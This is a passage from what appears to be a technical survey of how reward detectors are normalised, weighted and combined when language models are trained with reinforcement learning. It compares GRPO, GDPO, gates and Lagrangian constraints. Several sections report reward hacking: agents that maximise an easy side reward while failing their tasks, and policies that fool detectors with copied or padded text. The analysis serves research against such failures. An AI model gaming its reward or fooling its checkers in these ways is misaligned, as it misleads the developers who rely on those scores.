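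### How a small weight can vanish

In some groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels a reward's weight completely. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers to a maths problem, and two of them meet a length limit. If the length reward has weight $w$, the totals are $w$, $w$, 0 and 0. Their standard deviation is $0.58w$, so the advantages are 0.87 for the short answers and −0.87 for the long ones, whether $w$ is 0.01 or 1.

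Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the consequences on language-model agents that carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. The agents got 10 points for completing a task and a small extra reward for correctly predicting what they would observe next. The extra reward could change an episode's total by no more than its coefficient. At each coefficient Wang tried (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1), the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing at most 1% of their tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward.

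This signal was unusually easy to exploit because an agent can make its observations easy to predict by doing nothing useful. Most detectors are harder to exploit, but the same arithmetic applies to all of them. When the main detector gives every output in a group the same score, the minor detectors alone determine the update, which stays at full strength.

### Normalising each detector separately

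Liu and colleagues' method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), came out in January 2026. It computes z-scores for each detector within the group and applies the weights afterwards:

$$A_i = \sum_j w_j\, \frac{s_{j,i} - \mathrm{mean}(s_j)}{\mathrm{sd}(s_j)}$$

GDPO's second normalisation, over all prompts in the batch, keeps the advantages from growing as developers add detectors. The unit of a detector's score no longer matters, and a small weight stays small even in a group where every answer is wrong. Ichihara and colleagues' earlier method has the same first step but lacks the weights and the second normalisation.

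In the example with two outputs, totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41 before the second normalisation, twice as large as those for totals of 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues also describe three outputs that each satisfy one criterion, with scores of (1, 1, 0) on the first and (0, 0, 1) on the second. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero because the two sets of z-scores are exact opposites, although Liu and colleagues write that the advantages would be non-zero.

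GRPO and GDPO do differ for larger groups. Suppose four outputs score (1, 0, 0, 0) on one criterion and (0, 1, 1, 0) on the other. GRPO treats the first three alike, since each totals 1. GDPO gives the first output 0.63 and the next two 0.37, because fewer outputs satisfied the first criterion. It therefore favours the rarer success, even though nobody chose that priority.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on tasks with rule-based rewards. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to call software tools with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO gave 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted outputs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation had helped Wang's agents, but it left this model with no correctly formatted outputs. Liu and colleagues also trained three models on mathematics, with rewards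 for correctness and for staying under 4,000 tokens, and tested each on five benchmarks. GDPO had fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four, and the same in one.

Other teams report smaller or less consistent benefits. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, found an average improvement of 2% over GRPO in answering questions about images. Ye and colleagues used GDPO with continuous scores from language-model judges, which are closer to a classifier reward, and also did better than with GRPO. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained coding models with seven rewards and found hardly any difference at three of four model sizes:

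| Qwen2.5-Coder model | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

The figures are the average shares of problems solved at the first attempt on four benchmarks. CorrGRPO, the researchers' own method, keeps GRPO's weighted sum and changes only the divisor. In GRPO the divisor is the square root of the sum of all the rewards' variances and covariances, so a reward with a large scale dominates it. In one of their examples, one of three rewards supplies 91% of the sum. CorrGRPO uses correlations instead of covariances, which changes only the size of each prompt's update and leaves the detectors' relative influence the same. Its better results on these tasks therefore can't come from giving the rewards equal influence,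 which is the usual argument for GDPO.

Verma (2026) independently developed a similar method, also called GDPO. In *What Broke & Why*, he used it to train a search agent with separate scores for answer accuracy, grounding in sources, cost, redundancy and number of actions. None of his four versions beat a single combined reward, but one crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory, so this was not a clean comparison. Verma blames correlations between the scores, since searches that found good answers also tended to cost more. That would make sense if the cost penalty had varied little on its original scale, because normalising it would then have turned a mild penalty into a strong one that opposed the accuracy reward on the same outputs.

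### Inflating the noise of a nearly constant detector

GDPO's formula can magnify tiny differences between scores, which matters for detectors that give almost every output a high score. Suppose a civility detector gives four polite summaries scores of 0.9990, 0.9991, 0.9992 and 0.9993. Their z-scores are −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would have the same z-scores. Meaningless variation in the fourth decimal place therefore pushes the policy as strongly as the difference between a rude summary and a polite one.

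Pass/fail detectors have a related problem. If a toxicity detector flags one of 16 summaries, that summary gets a z-score of −3.75. If an entailment detector fails eight of the 16, each of the eight gets −0.97. With equal weights, the penalty for a false alarm about a summary that mentions a gay man would be nearly four times the penalty for an unsupported claim.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) analyses the same division in ordinary GRPO. It derives a lower limit on the noise in the training signal for a prompt, and this limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. GDPO performs the division separately for each detector, so a detector whose scores barely vary can add noise even when the total reward varies a lot.

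Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Chen and colleagues rely on this constant to stabilise rewards that barely vary. But the default in Wang's training software was 0.000001, which would change the z-scores of the civility scores above by less than 1%, because their standard deviation is 0.00013. A constant of 0.01 would shrink those z-scores to 0.015 or less. The developer has to choose the constant for each detector, because 0.01 is large for ArmoRM and negligible for Skywork.

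Another option is to divide each classifier's scores by a fixed spread, measured once on the starting model's outputs to many prompts. A civility detector whose scores rarely vary would then have little effect on the reward for ordinary documents but would still lower it for a rude summary. The fixed spreads can become outdated as the policy changes, so they need to be remeasured occasionally.

Viswanathan and colleagues remove small differences between scores before normalisation. They run a reward model several times with random parts of the network switched off, use the variation between runs to estimate its uncertainty, and group scores that are too close to distinguish. If all the summaries of a document fall into one group, the detector contributes nothing to the update. In tests on following instructions and mathematics, policies trained on these grouped scores never did significantly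 worse than policies trained on raw scores, and often did much better.

### When an easy reward dominates

A weight can also have little effect because one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with equal weights on correctness and length. Models in these experiments typically reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped at first. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, training reduced the share of overlong answers from 85.6% to 2.1% with GRPO and 0.2% with GDPO. Accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO.

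The researchers then reduced the weight on length to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The first two reductions changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 points with GDPO, and not always in the expected direction. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Under GRPO, the first two reductions may have had little effect partly because the weight cancels in groups of wrong answers. The weight doesn't cancel under GDPO, so the small effect there needs a different explanation. With a lower weight, the policy learns to give short answers more slowly, but it still learns to do so unless the correctness reward counteracts the length reward, and the correctness reward provides little signal on problems that the model rarely solves.

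Developers can't assume that halving a term's weight halves its effect on the model. In a summariser's reward, the toxicity term is probably easy to satisfy and the faithfulness term is probably harder. Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only for correct answers, which is one of the combination rules in the next section.

### Weights that express priorities

In a complementary composite, the weights reflect how much of one property the developer would give up for another. Equal weights are also a judgement about this trade-off. They make sense if the developer has no reason to favour any property, but only once a one-point difference means about the same thing on every score.

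The most direct way to choose weights is to train with several settings and look at the results. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) did this for a model that answers questions from reference passages. It used three purpose-built reward models, with weights of 0.3 on relevance, 0.5 on factuality and 0.3 on completeness. The researchers then varied only the weight on relevance:

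| Weight on relevance | Average length | Relevance score | Factuality score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 74.9 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 98.7 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 109.6 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 |

Changing a weight by 0.1 had a large effect on all three scores, unlike in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Here the rewards conflicted, since adding background from the passages made answers more complete but less relevant. The stated weights again differ from the effective ones. The relevance model gave a reward of +1 or −1 for every clause, while the completeness model scored the whole answer once. With a weight of 0.3, relevance could contribute up to 3 points in a ten-clause answer. Hand tuning is justified to the extent that someone judges the outputs directly. If the developer compares settings only by the detectors' scores, the detectors' errors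 will affect which setting is chosen.

Regression on human preferences replaces this trial and error with an estimate. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, had a language model score each response on 13 features, such as factuality, readability and bias, and added length as a fourteenth. They standardised the features and fitted a logistic regression to pairs of responses in which one was preferred:

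$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_j w_j (s_j(y_1) - s_j(y_2))}}$$

The fitted $w_j$ become the weights.

The regression had only 14 weights to estimate, so the result depended little on the sample. Go and colleagues fitted two versions on separate sets of 10,000 pairs, and their scores stayed close even on the best of 256 responses, while those of two conventional reward models diverged. With Claude as the judge, the best of 16 responses beat a random one 74% of the time when the regression chose it and 59% when a conventional reward model of the same size did. On a second dataset the difference was much smaller, at 58% to 56%. The regression can learn which features people care about, but all 13 scored features came from the same language model. A flaw that model overlooks could be missing from all of them, and changing the weights would not correct for it.

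Some properties matter more for certain prompts. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which scores a response on 19 objectives and uses a small gating network to set their weights for each prompt. The gate could give more weight to safety for a question about explosives and to correctness for one about algebra. Because it takes only the prompt as input, a policy can't change the weights by writing a different response, at least in a single-turn conversation. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, but it computes all 19 scores with a single linear layer on top of one Llama model's features, so a lineage audit would count them as one detector.

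Weights can also change during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) addresses a limitation of fixed weighted sums. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two properties. A developer might want the third, but no fixed weights that sum to 1 would select it, because its weighted score is always 0.4 and one of the others always scores at least 0.5. The researchers adjust the weights based either on how much a new result extends the set of available trade-offs or on the gradients of the objectives. They report better trade-offs in fewer training steps than with fixed weights. Both methods use the rewards to measure progress, so a policy that starts exploiting a detector would appear to be improving on that property.

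### Treating stated weights as evidence

A developer who writes down weights has usually checked them on only a few kinds of prompt. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the stated weights $\tilde w$ as evidence about the true ones, $w^*$. It assumes that a designer tends to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in the environment $\tilde M$ where the designer tested them:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;\middle|\; \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

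Here $\xi$ is the system's behaviour, $\phi(\xi)$ represents its features, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the designer picks good weights. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over $w^*$.

In a composite reward, the features would be the properties the detectors measure. Suppose the summariser's developers tried their weights only on inspection reports, where every summary was civil under any weights. The toxicity term then adds the same constant for every $\tilde w$ and cancels out of the formula. Even if the developers set the toxicity weight to 1, we can't infer from that how much they would care about toxicity if the system later had to summarise angry emails.

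*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to a designer who writes a separate reward for each of several environments. The method combines these rewards by assuming they are independent given the true reward. This is similar to assuming that detectors make independent errors, and it can fail in the same way. If the designer forgets about omissions in every environment, the method would count that one mistake as several independent pieces of evidence that omissions don't matter.

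Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study how to combine two sources that conflict. Multiplying their probabilities, the standard way to combine evidence, is unsafe if one source is based on wrong assumptions. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, instead allows for a broader range of possible rewards. They found that it balanced caution and informativeness well, but in a toy environment far simpler than text generation.

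### Weights that reduce error

In a redundant composite there are no priorities to express, and the best weights are those that leave the least error. For an error covariance matrix $\Sigma$, they are

$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This inverse-covariance rule gives less weight to detectors with large errors and to detectors that repeat one another's errors.

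Suppose detectors A, B and C each have an error variance of 1. A and B have an error correlation of 0.8, and C's errors are independent of both. Equal weights give an error variance of $(3 + 2 \times 0.8)/9 = 0.511$. The optimal weights are 0.26 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.47 for C, which give 0.474. The average of A and B has an error variance of 0.9, only slightly below C's 1, so the pair should get only slightly more total weight than C.

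In the earlier normal model of best-of-16, the improvement would raise the winner's expected quality only slightly, from 1.44 to 1.45. Averaging only A and C would give an error variance of 0.5, which is also lower than with equal weights on all three, and would remove the need to run B.

Even this small gain depends on knowing the covariances. Suppose C's error variance is 2, but the developer estimates it as 1 from a sample. The weights calculated from that estimate then leave an error variance of 0.70, while equal weights leave 0.62. Equal weights do better whenever C's true variance is more than about a third higher than the estimate. An estimate from a few hundred labels can easily be that far off if C's mistakes are rare, and training can change the variance afterwards.

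The formula can also produce negative weights. If A has error variance 1, B has 4 and their correlation is 0.8, the optimal weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Subtracting B's score cancels part of the error it shares with A. That works for a fixed set of outputs, but in training it would reward the policy for writing outputs that B rates badly. Restricting the weights to zero or above would give A all the weight in this case.

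In their experiment with five judges and 32 attempts at each maths problem, Afrin and Shihab also compared six ways to combine the scores. The table gives the number of correct picks on 120 test problems, of which 44 had a correct attempt to find:

| Rule | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE, which models hidden influences on several judges | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Inverse-covariance weights, none negative | 13 |
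| Lowest of the five scores | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |

No rule was reliably better than the plain mean. Three beat it by a single problem, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. The rules differed more in how much they overstated the winner's quality. The best single judge overstated it by 0.104 more than the mean did, on a standardised scale. Every alternative overstated it more than the mean did except inverse-covariance weighting, whose small advantage was within the margin of error.

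In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that equal weights on standardised predictors often work about as well on new cases as weights fitted by regression. Economists have repeatedly found that a simple average of forecasts is hard to beat with theoretically optimal weights, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation, as in the example with C, is that estimating the weights adds error that can exceed the gain. Both findings assume that every predictor is positively correlated with the outcome, and Dawes's applies to standardised scores, so neither supports adding raw outputs from Skywork and ArmoRM.

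Once the summariser's developers add a second entailment detector, they have to set both kinds of weight. Equal weights on all four detectors would give faithfulness half of the total weight, though nobody decided that it should count for more. They can avoid this by averaging the two entailment scores first and then weighting faithfulness, civility and general quality according to their priorities. If the two entailment detectors have the same error variance, equal weights within the pair are optimal however strongly their errors correlate, so the developers don't need to estimate the correlation.

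## Choosing between a sum, a minimum, a gate and a constraint

Once the scores share a scale, the developer still has to decide whether a high score on one property can make up for a low score on another. Suppose the document summariser receives an angry email exchange and can write three summaries. The first is a polite fabrication, which scores 1 for civility and 0 for faithfulness. The second is accurate but repeats every insult, so it scores 0 and 1. The third is mediocre on both, at 0.45 and 0.45. Different rules prefer different summaries:

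| Rule | Polite fabrication | Accurate but rude | Mediocre on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two scores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Gate: faithfulness, plus civility if faithfulness is at least 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

No weighted sum selects the third summary, for the same reason as with the three policies in the last section. The minimum and the product both select it. The gate selects the accurate but rude summary, because it applies only to faithfulness.

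In multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies policies with several rewards, an option is Pareto-optimal if no other option improves one property without making another worse. All three summaries are Pareto-optimal. But a weighted sum can find only options on the outer edge (the convex hull) of the set of score pairs, so it misses the third summary, which lies just inside the straight line between the other two.

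### One output at a time, or the average of many

A policy that writes the fabrication half the time and the rude summary the other half averages 0.5 on each property, which beats the mediocre summary on both. But every reader gets either a fabrication or a rude summary.

The developer therefore has to decide what the rule applies to. If $s$ stands for the scores of one output and $u$ for the combination rule, training can aim for either of two quantities:

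$$\mathbb{E}[u(s)] \qquad \text{or} \qquad u(\mathbb{E}[s])$$

The first, the expected scalarised return, combines the scores of each output and then averages the results. The second, the scalarised expected return, averages each score over many outputs and then combines the averages. For a weighted sum, the two are equal. For the minimum, the half-and-half policy gets 0 under the first and 0.5 under the second. A policy that always writes the mediocre summary gets 0.45 under both.

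Judging each output separately suits most properties of text, because someone who reads one summary doesn't benefit from a good average across all of them. Averages suit quantities that add up across outputs, such as compute. A rule inside the reward function applies to each output automatically, because training maximises the average of rewards calculated for single outputs. Constraints usually limit averages. A developer who asks for the most civility with an average faithfulness of at least 0.4 would get civil fabrications 60% of the time and faithful insults the other 40%.

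### A weighted sum lets one score pay for another

In a weighted sum, $R = \sum_j w_j s_j$, the trade-off between properties stays the same however low one of them has fallen. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, point out that one dangerously low score can therefore give the same total as several mildly low ones, and that improving a score that is already good enough adds as much reward as improving one that is unacceptable.

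A policy trained on a sum can raise its total through whichever terms are easiest to increase. Verma also trained his search agent on a plain weighted sum. The sum combined a correctness score (F1, here the word overlap with the reference answer) with a bonus for words found in the retrieved passages, and subtracted penalties for tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls. By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%, even though the grounding measure was about 88%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, when outputs ran into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

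He concludes that new weights would only move the problem, which is partly right. If the weight on correctness exceeded the combined range of the other terms, every right answer would outscore every wrong one. But the other terms would still determine which wrong answers were reinforced, and on hard questions most answers are wrong. The size of the decline is uncertain, because two evaluations of one of Verma's later models, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a larger gap than the decline.

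### The minimum fails when every detector is wrong

The minimum, $R = \min_j s_j$, assumes that a given score means the same thing on every detector. On the raw scales from the last section, the minimum of a Skywork score of −19.3 and an ArmoRM score of 0.032 is just the Skywork score.

In a redundant panel, the minimum overrates an output only if every detector does. Suppose a summary's true faithfulness is 0.2. One entailment detector wrongly gives it 0.95, while another correctly gives it 0.2. The average is 0.58 and the minimum is 0.2. The minimum doesn't provide this protection in a complementary composite, and neither does averaging.

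Shared error passes straight through. If we again split each detector's error into a common part $c$ and an independent part $u_j$, then

$$\min_j\,(q + c + u_j) = q + c + \min_j u_j$$

Both the average and the minimum let the shared error $c$ through. The minimum is the average minus a penalty for disagreement between detectors, and $c$ doesn't affect how much they disagree. With pass/fail detectors, the minimum passes an output only if every detector does, so the share of bad outputs it lets through is the joint miss rate.

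The drawback of this caution is that any false alarm becomes a veto. Four detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of good outputs, independently, would together veto 19% of them. A toxicity detector that flags the word "gay" could veto an accurate summary of a news story about a gay couple, whatever the other detectors scored.

The minimum also ignores everything except the lowest score. Outputs with scores of (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4) earn the same reward, so the policy has no incentive to keep the 0.9. A soft minimum restores some of that incentive:

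$$R = -\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_j e^{-t s_j}\right)$$

For $t$ near zero this is close to the average, and for large $t$ it approaches the minimum. In the email example, the mediocre summary wins once $t$ exceeds about 0.4.

### Adding logarithms to require every property

A sum can also penalise very low scores if the developer first transforms each one. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a transformation for reward models trained on pairs of outputs. The scores of these models have no natural zero, so the method compares each output with a reference. With $\sigma$ as the function that turns log odds into a probability, $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$ is the modelled probability that someone prefers the output to the reference. The reward is

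$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\left(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, $u$ is the log-probability that the output is better than the reference on every property, a logical AND. This holds only if the judgements of different properties are independent once the prompt and the output are fixed.

Suppose one output has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and another has 0.45 and 0.99. A plain sum of log odds scores them equally, at 4.39. The products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so with a KL penalty of strength 1, training on the sum of log probabilities would multiply the first output's probability by a factor about 1.8 times as large as the second's. A classifier trained on good and bad examples needs no reference, because its output is already a probability. The summariser's developers could add $\log(1-p_{\text{tox}})$ and $\log p_{\text{ent}}$,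 provided that the probabilities are calibrated.

To test the rule, Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw scores, and counted an output as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often in best-of-K, with K up to 191, and at every KL distance in training. Its advantage was much larger far from the starting model, but it was also ahead close to the starting model, where there was little reward hacking, which suggests that requiring both properties helped in itself. In separate runs with a single reward, the transformation also reduced two shortcuts, writing answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

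The evaluator in the two-property test was a larger model trained on the same preference data as the reward models. If the labels did not reflect a flaw, the evaluator and the reward models could all have missed it.

The choice of reference matters. A single constant reference for all prompts did worse than the raw reward. References also serve as weights, because a property with a low reference saturates early, and further reward then comes mainly from improving the other properties.

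The formula assumes that each probability is right. If three detectors all score a bad output at 0.95, the product is still 0.86. It also counts the same evidence more than once when detectors are redundant. Adding an exact copy of the entailment detector would turn $p_{\text{ent}}$ into $p_{\text{ent}}^2$, which doubles the weight on faithfulness.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues use a different curve, borrowed from economists' models of diminishing returns. In the version that worked best, with a threshold $\tau$ of zero and a penalty factor $\beta$ of 2, each score $r$ becomes

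$$f(r) = \begin{cases} \log(r - \tau + 1) & \text{if } r > \tau \\ \beta\,(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

An improvement from −2 to −1 then adds 2 to the reward, while one from 2 to 3 adds 0.29. The researchers applied the curve to the harmlessness score and left the helpfulness score unchanged. An automatic judge preferred the resulting policy to one trained on the plain sum in 75% of untied comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. The policy and both reward models started from the same Gemma model, which a lineage audit would flag. The rule is still a sum, so a helpfulness score of 5 would outweigh a harmlessness score of −2.

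### A gate depends on the detector that opens it

A gate counts one score only when another is high enough. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open language models, describes a switch between a safety reward and a helpfulness reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safe}} & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_{\text{safe}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{help}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

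On ordinary prompts, responses that pass the threshold are scored on helpfulness alone, so the policy gains nothing by making a safe response safer. But the threshold caught only 55% of unsafe responses on Meta's test set, although 89% of those it flagged were unsafe. If the same rate held on untagged prompts, 45% of unsafe responses would receive their full helpfulness score.

The switch can also reward a response for being less safe. On an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but only 0.05 if its safety score is 0.16.

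Liu and colleagues used a gate on the mathematics task from the last section, where an easy length reward had pulled the model away from correctness. Their conditioned reward gives the point for staying under 4,000 tokens only if the answer is correct. The mean accuracy below covers all five benchmarks:

| Training method | Answers that can earn the length reward | Mean accuracy | AIME accuracy | Overlong AIME answers |
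|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | All | 68.3% | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Correct only | 68.3% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | All | 68.9% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Correct only | 70.3% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GRPO, the gain on AIME came with losses of about one point on three other benchmarks. Overlong answers returned mainly on AIME, the hardest set, where nearly half of the answers were wrong and so earned nothing for being short. With the gate, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers, whereas the first reductions had hardly any effect without it. Part of the reason is that when every answer in a group is wrong, they all now get a reward of zero, so length alone can no longer drive the update.

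Verma replaced his sum with a gate that opens gradually. With $F$ as the F1 score and $a$ as the grounding bonus minus the penalties, the reward is

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,a$$

The factor $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at $F = 0.5$ and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so a partly right answer earns some credit for grounding. Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking. A run without the gate did worse but didn't collapse, while a run on F1 alone collapsed at around step 600. He warns that the gate stays closed if almost every answer is wrong, and suggests supervised training or partial credit to get the model started. When the factor is 0, the penalties vanish along with the bonus, so the agent isn't penalized for repeated searches on a question it can't answer.

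Both of these gates compare the output with a known answer. Llama 2's gate is a learned model, and the summariser would need one too, because no exact check for faithfulness exists. If its developers counted the quality score only when the entailment score was at least 0.5, a false summary that the entailment detector missed would still receive the quality score. Requiring two entailment detectors to agree would help only when at least one of them catches the false summary.

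### Constraints learn their weights

A constraint sets a minimum for a property and leaves training to find the weight that achieves it. The problem is to maximise a main reward $r_0$ while the averages of the other rewards stay above their thresholds:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r_0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_i] \ge \theta_i \;\text{ for each } i$$

The usual method gives each constraint an adjustable weight $\mu_i \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and trains the policy on

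$$\mathbb{E}[r_0] + \sum_i \mu_i\left(\mathbb{E}[r_i] - \theta_i\right)$$

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the multipliers. Each $\mu_i$ rises when the average of $r_i$ is below its threshold and falls, possibly to zero, when the average is above it. At each step the policy maximises a weighted sum, with weights that respond to its behaviour. Fixing the weights removes most of the constraint's effect. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a constrained problem but fixes the multipliers in advance, so it calls the result reward shaping.

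*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2024) maximises helpfulness under a limit on harm. Its cost model gives harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so the method requires the average cost plus a safety margin to be zero or less. Harmful responses can still occur when this constraint is met. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets the constraint if the margin is zero. A developer could instead assign a cost of 1 to each response that the detector flags as harmful and 0 to the rest, so that the average is the share of responses flagged.

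Dai and colleagues compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one property but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier. Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that human labellers judged harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. The researchers also collected new data in each round, so the drop wasn't due to the constraint alone. Harmlessness improved much less when they took the cost from a safety classifier's logits instead of their purpose-built cost model, which is discouraging for users of ready-made detectors. *Safe RLHF-V* extends the constrained approach to models that process images as well as text.

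Thresholds can also stop the policy from over-optimizing a detector's score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, which measures word overlap with the original reply. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the new reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text metrics as a proxy for true quality. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell.

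They then modelled quality as a function of both rewards together. Quality peaked at a different pair of scores than when they modelled each reward separately, which they attribute to the correlation between the rewards. Thresholds at the joint peak gave better results than thresholds at the separate peaks, so a developer who calibrates each detector by itself could set the wrong limits for the composite.

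The best version held both scores at their thresholds while keeping the policy as close as possible to the starting model. Its multipliers can become negative, so training pushes a score back down if it rises too high. It outperformed fixed weights tuned with the same number of preliminary runs, and was more stable when trained for three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% too high led to over-optimisation, and setting them 10% too low also reduced final quality, so a developer needs an anchor to find the right ones. The experiment was also small, with two rewards and an old model.

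The usual algorithm guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies over training, but the developer deploys the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) presents a method that guarantees convergence for the last policy. The guarantee applies to the learned reward models, so a policy can still satisfy every measured constraint with outputs that the detectors misjudge.

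*JudgePanel* (2026) applies a related idea to training a small judge model. It sets a target for each reward and gives more weight to rewards that are further below their targets. If a detector gives all outputs the same score, GDPO gets no signal from it, and with fixed weights that detector's share of the reward goes unused. Adaptive weights shift that share to the other rewards, and they did better than fixed weights in the paper's tests. However, if the policy has learned to fool a detector, this method would treat the property as achieved and give its reward less weight.

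### Which errors each rule protects against

The table assumes scores on a common scale. "One detector fooled" means another detector checks for the same flaw and scores the output correctly.

| Rule | One detector fooled | Scores already near the top | All detectors fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Dilutes the error | No protection: further gains still pay in full | No protection |
| Minimum | Protects | Ignores gains in all but the lowest score | No protection |
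| Sum of log-sigmoids | Protects partly: the correct low score costs a lot | Protects: further gains earn little | No protection |
| Gate | Protects only if the correct detector controls the gate | Protects only where a score has no value beyond opening the gate | No protection |
| Constraint on averages | Protects partly: the correct detector's weight rises if its average falls below the threshold | Protects: the weight falls once the average exceeds the threshold | No protection, though ceilings set with an anchor can limit the damage |

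The bridge report shows why the last column is uniform. Suppose the copied sentence about the inspectors' visit scores 0.99 for civility, 0.98 for entailment and 0.90 for quality, while a summary that reports the closure in its own words scores 0.99, 0.85 and 0.80. The copied sentence wins 0.96 to 0.88 on the average, 0.90 to 0.80 on the minimum and 0.87 to 0.67 on the product. With a gate that counts quality only when the other two scores are at least 0.5, it wins 0.90 to 0.80. It also satisfies any minimum-score constraint that the better summary satisfies.

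A rule that never lowers the reward for a higher score can't prefer the summary that mentions the closure, because that summary doesn't score higher on any detector. A ceiling of 0.85 on average entailment would remove the incentive to copy perfectly, but the policy could stay within it by adding a doubtful clause to the copied sentence and still leave out the closure.

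## What happens in training when the detectors share data

Every rule for combining detectors' scores lets a bad output through if all the detectors overrate it, so a developer needs to know how readily a model learns to produce such outputs in training. Researchers have tested this since 2023, first on reward models that differed only in their random seeds and later on scorers from different companies.

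### Large benefits with synthetic labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues got the most encouraging results, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used this "gold" model to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels, with 44 million parameters each in the main runs. All five had the same data, base model and settings, and differed only in the random seed, which changed the starting values of the last layer and the order of the training examples. In a second version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

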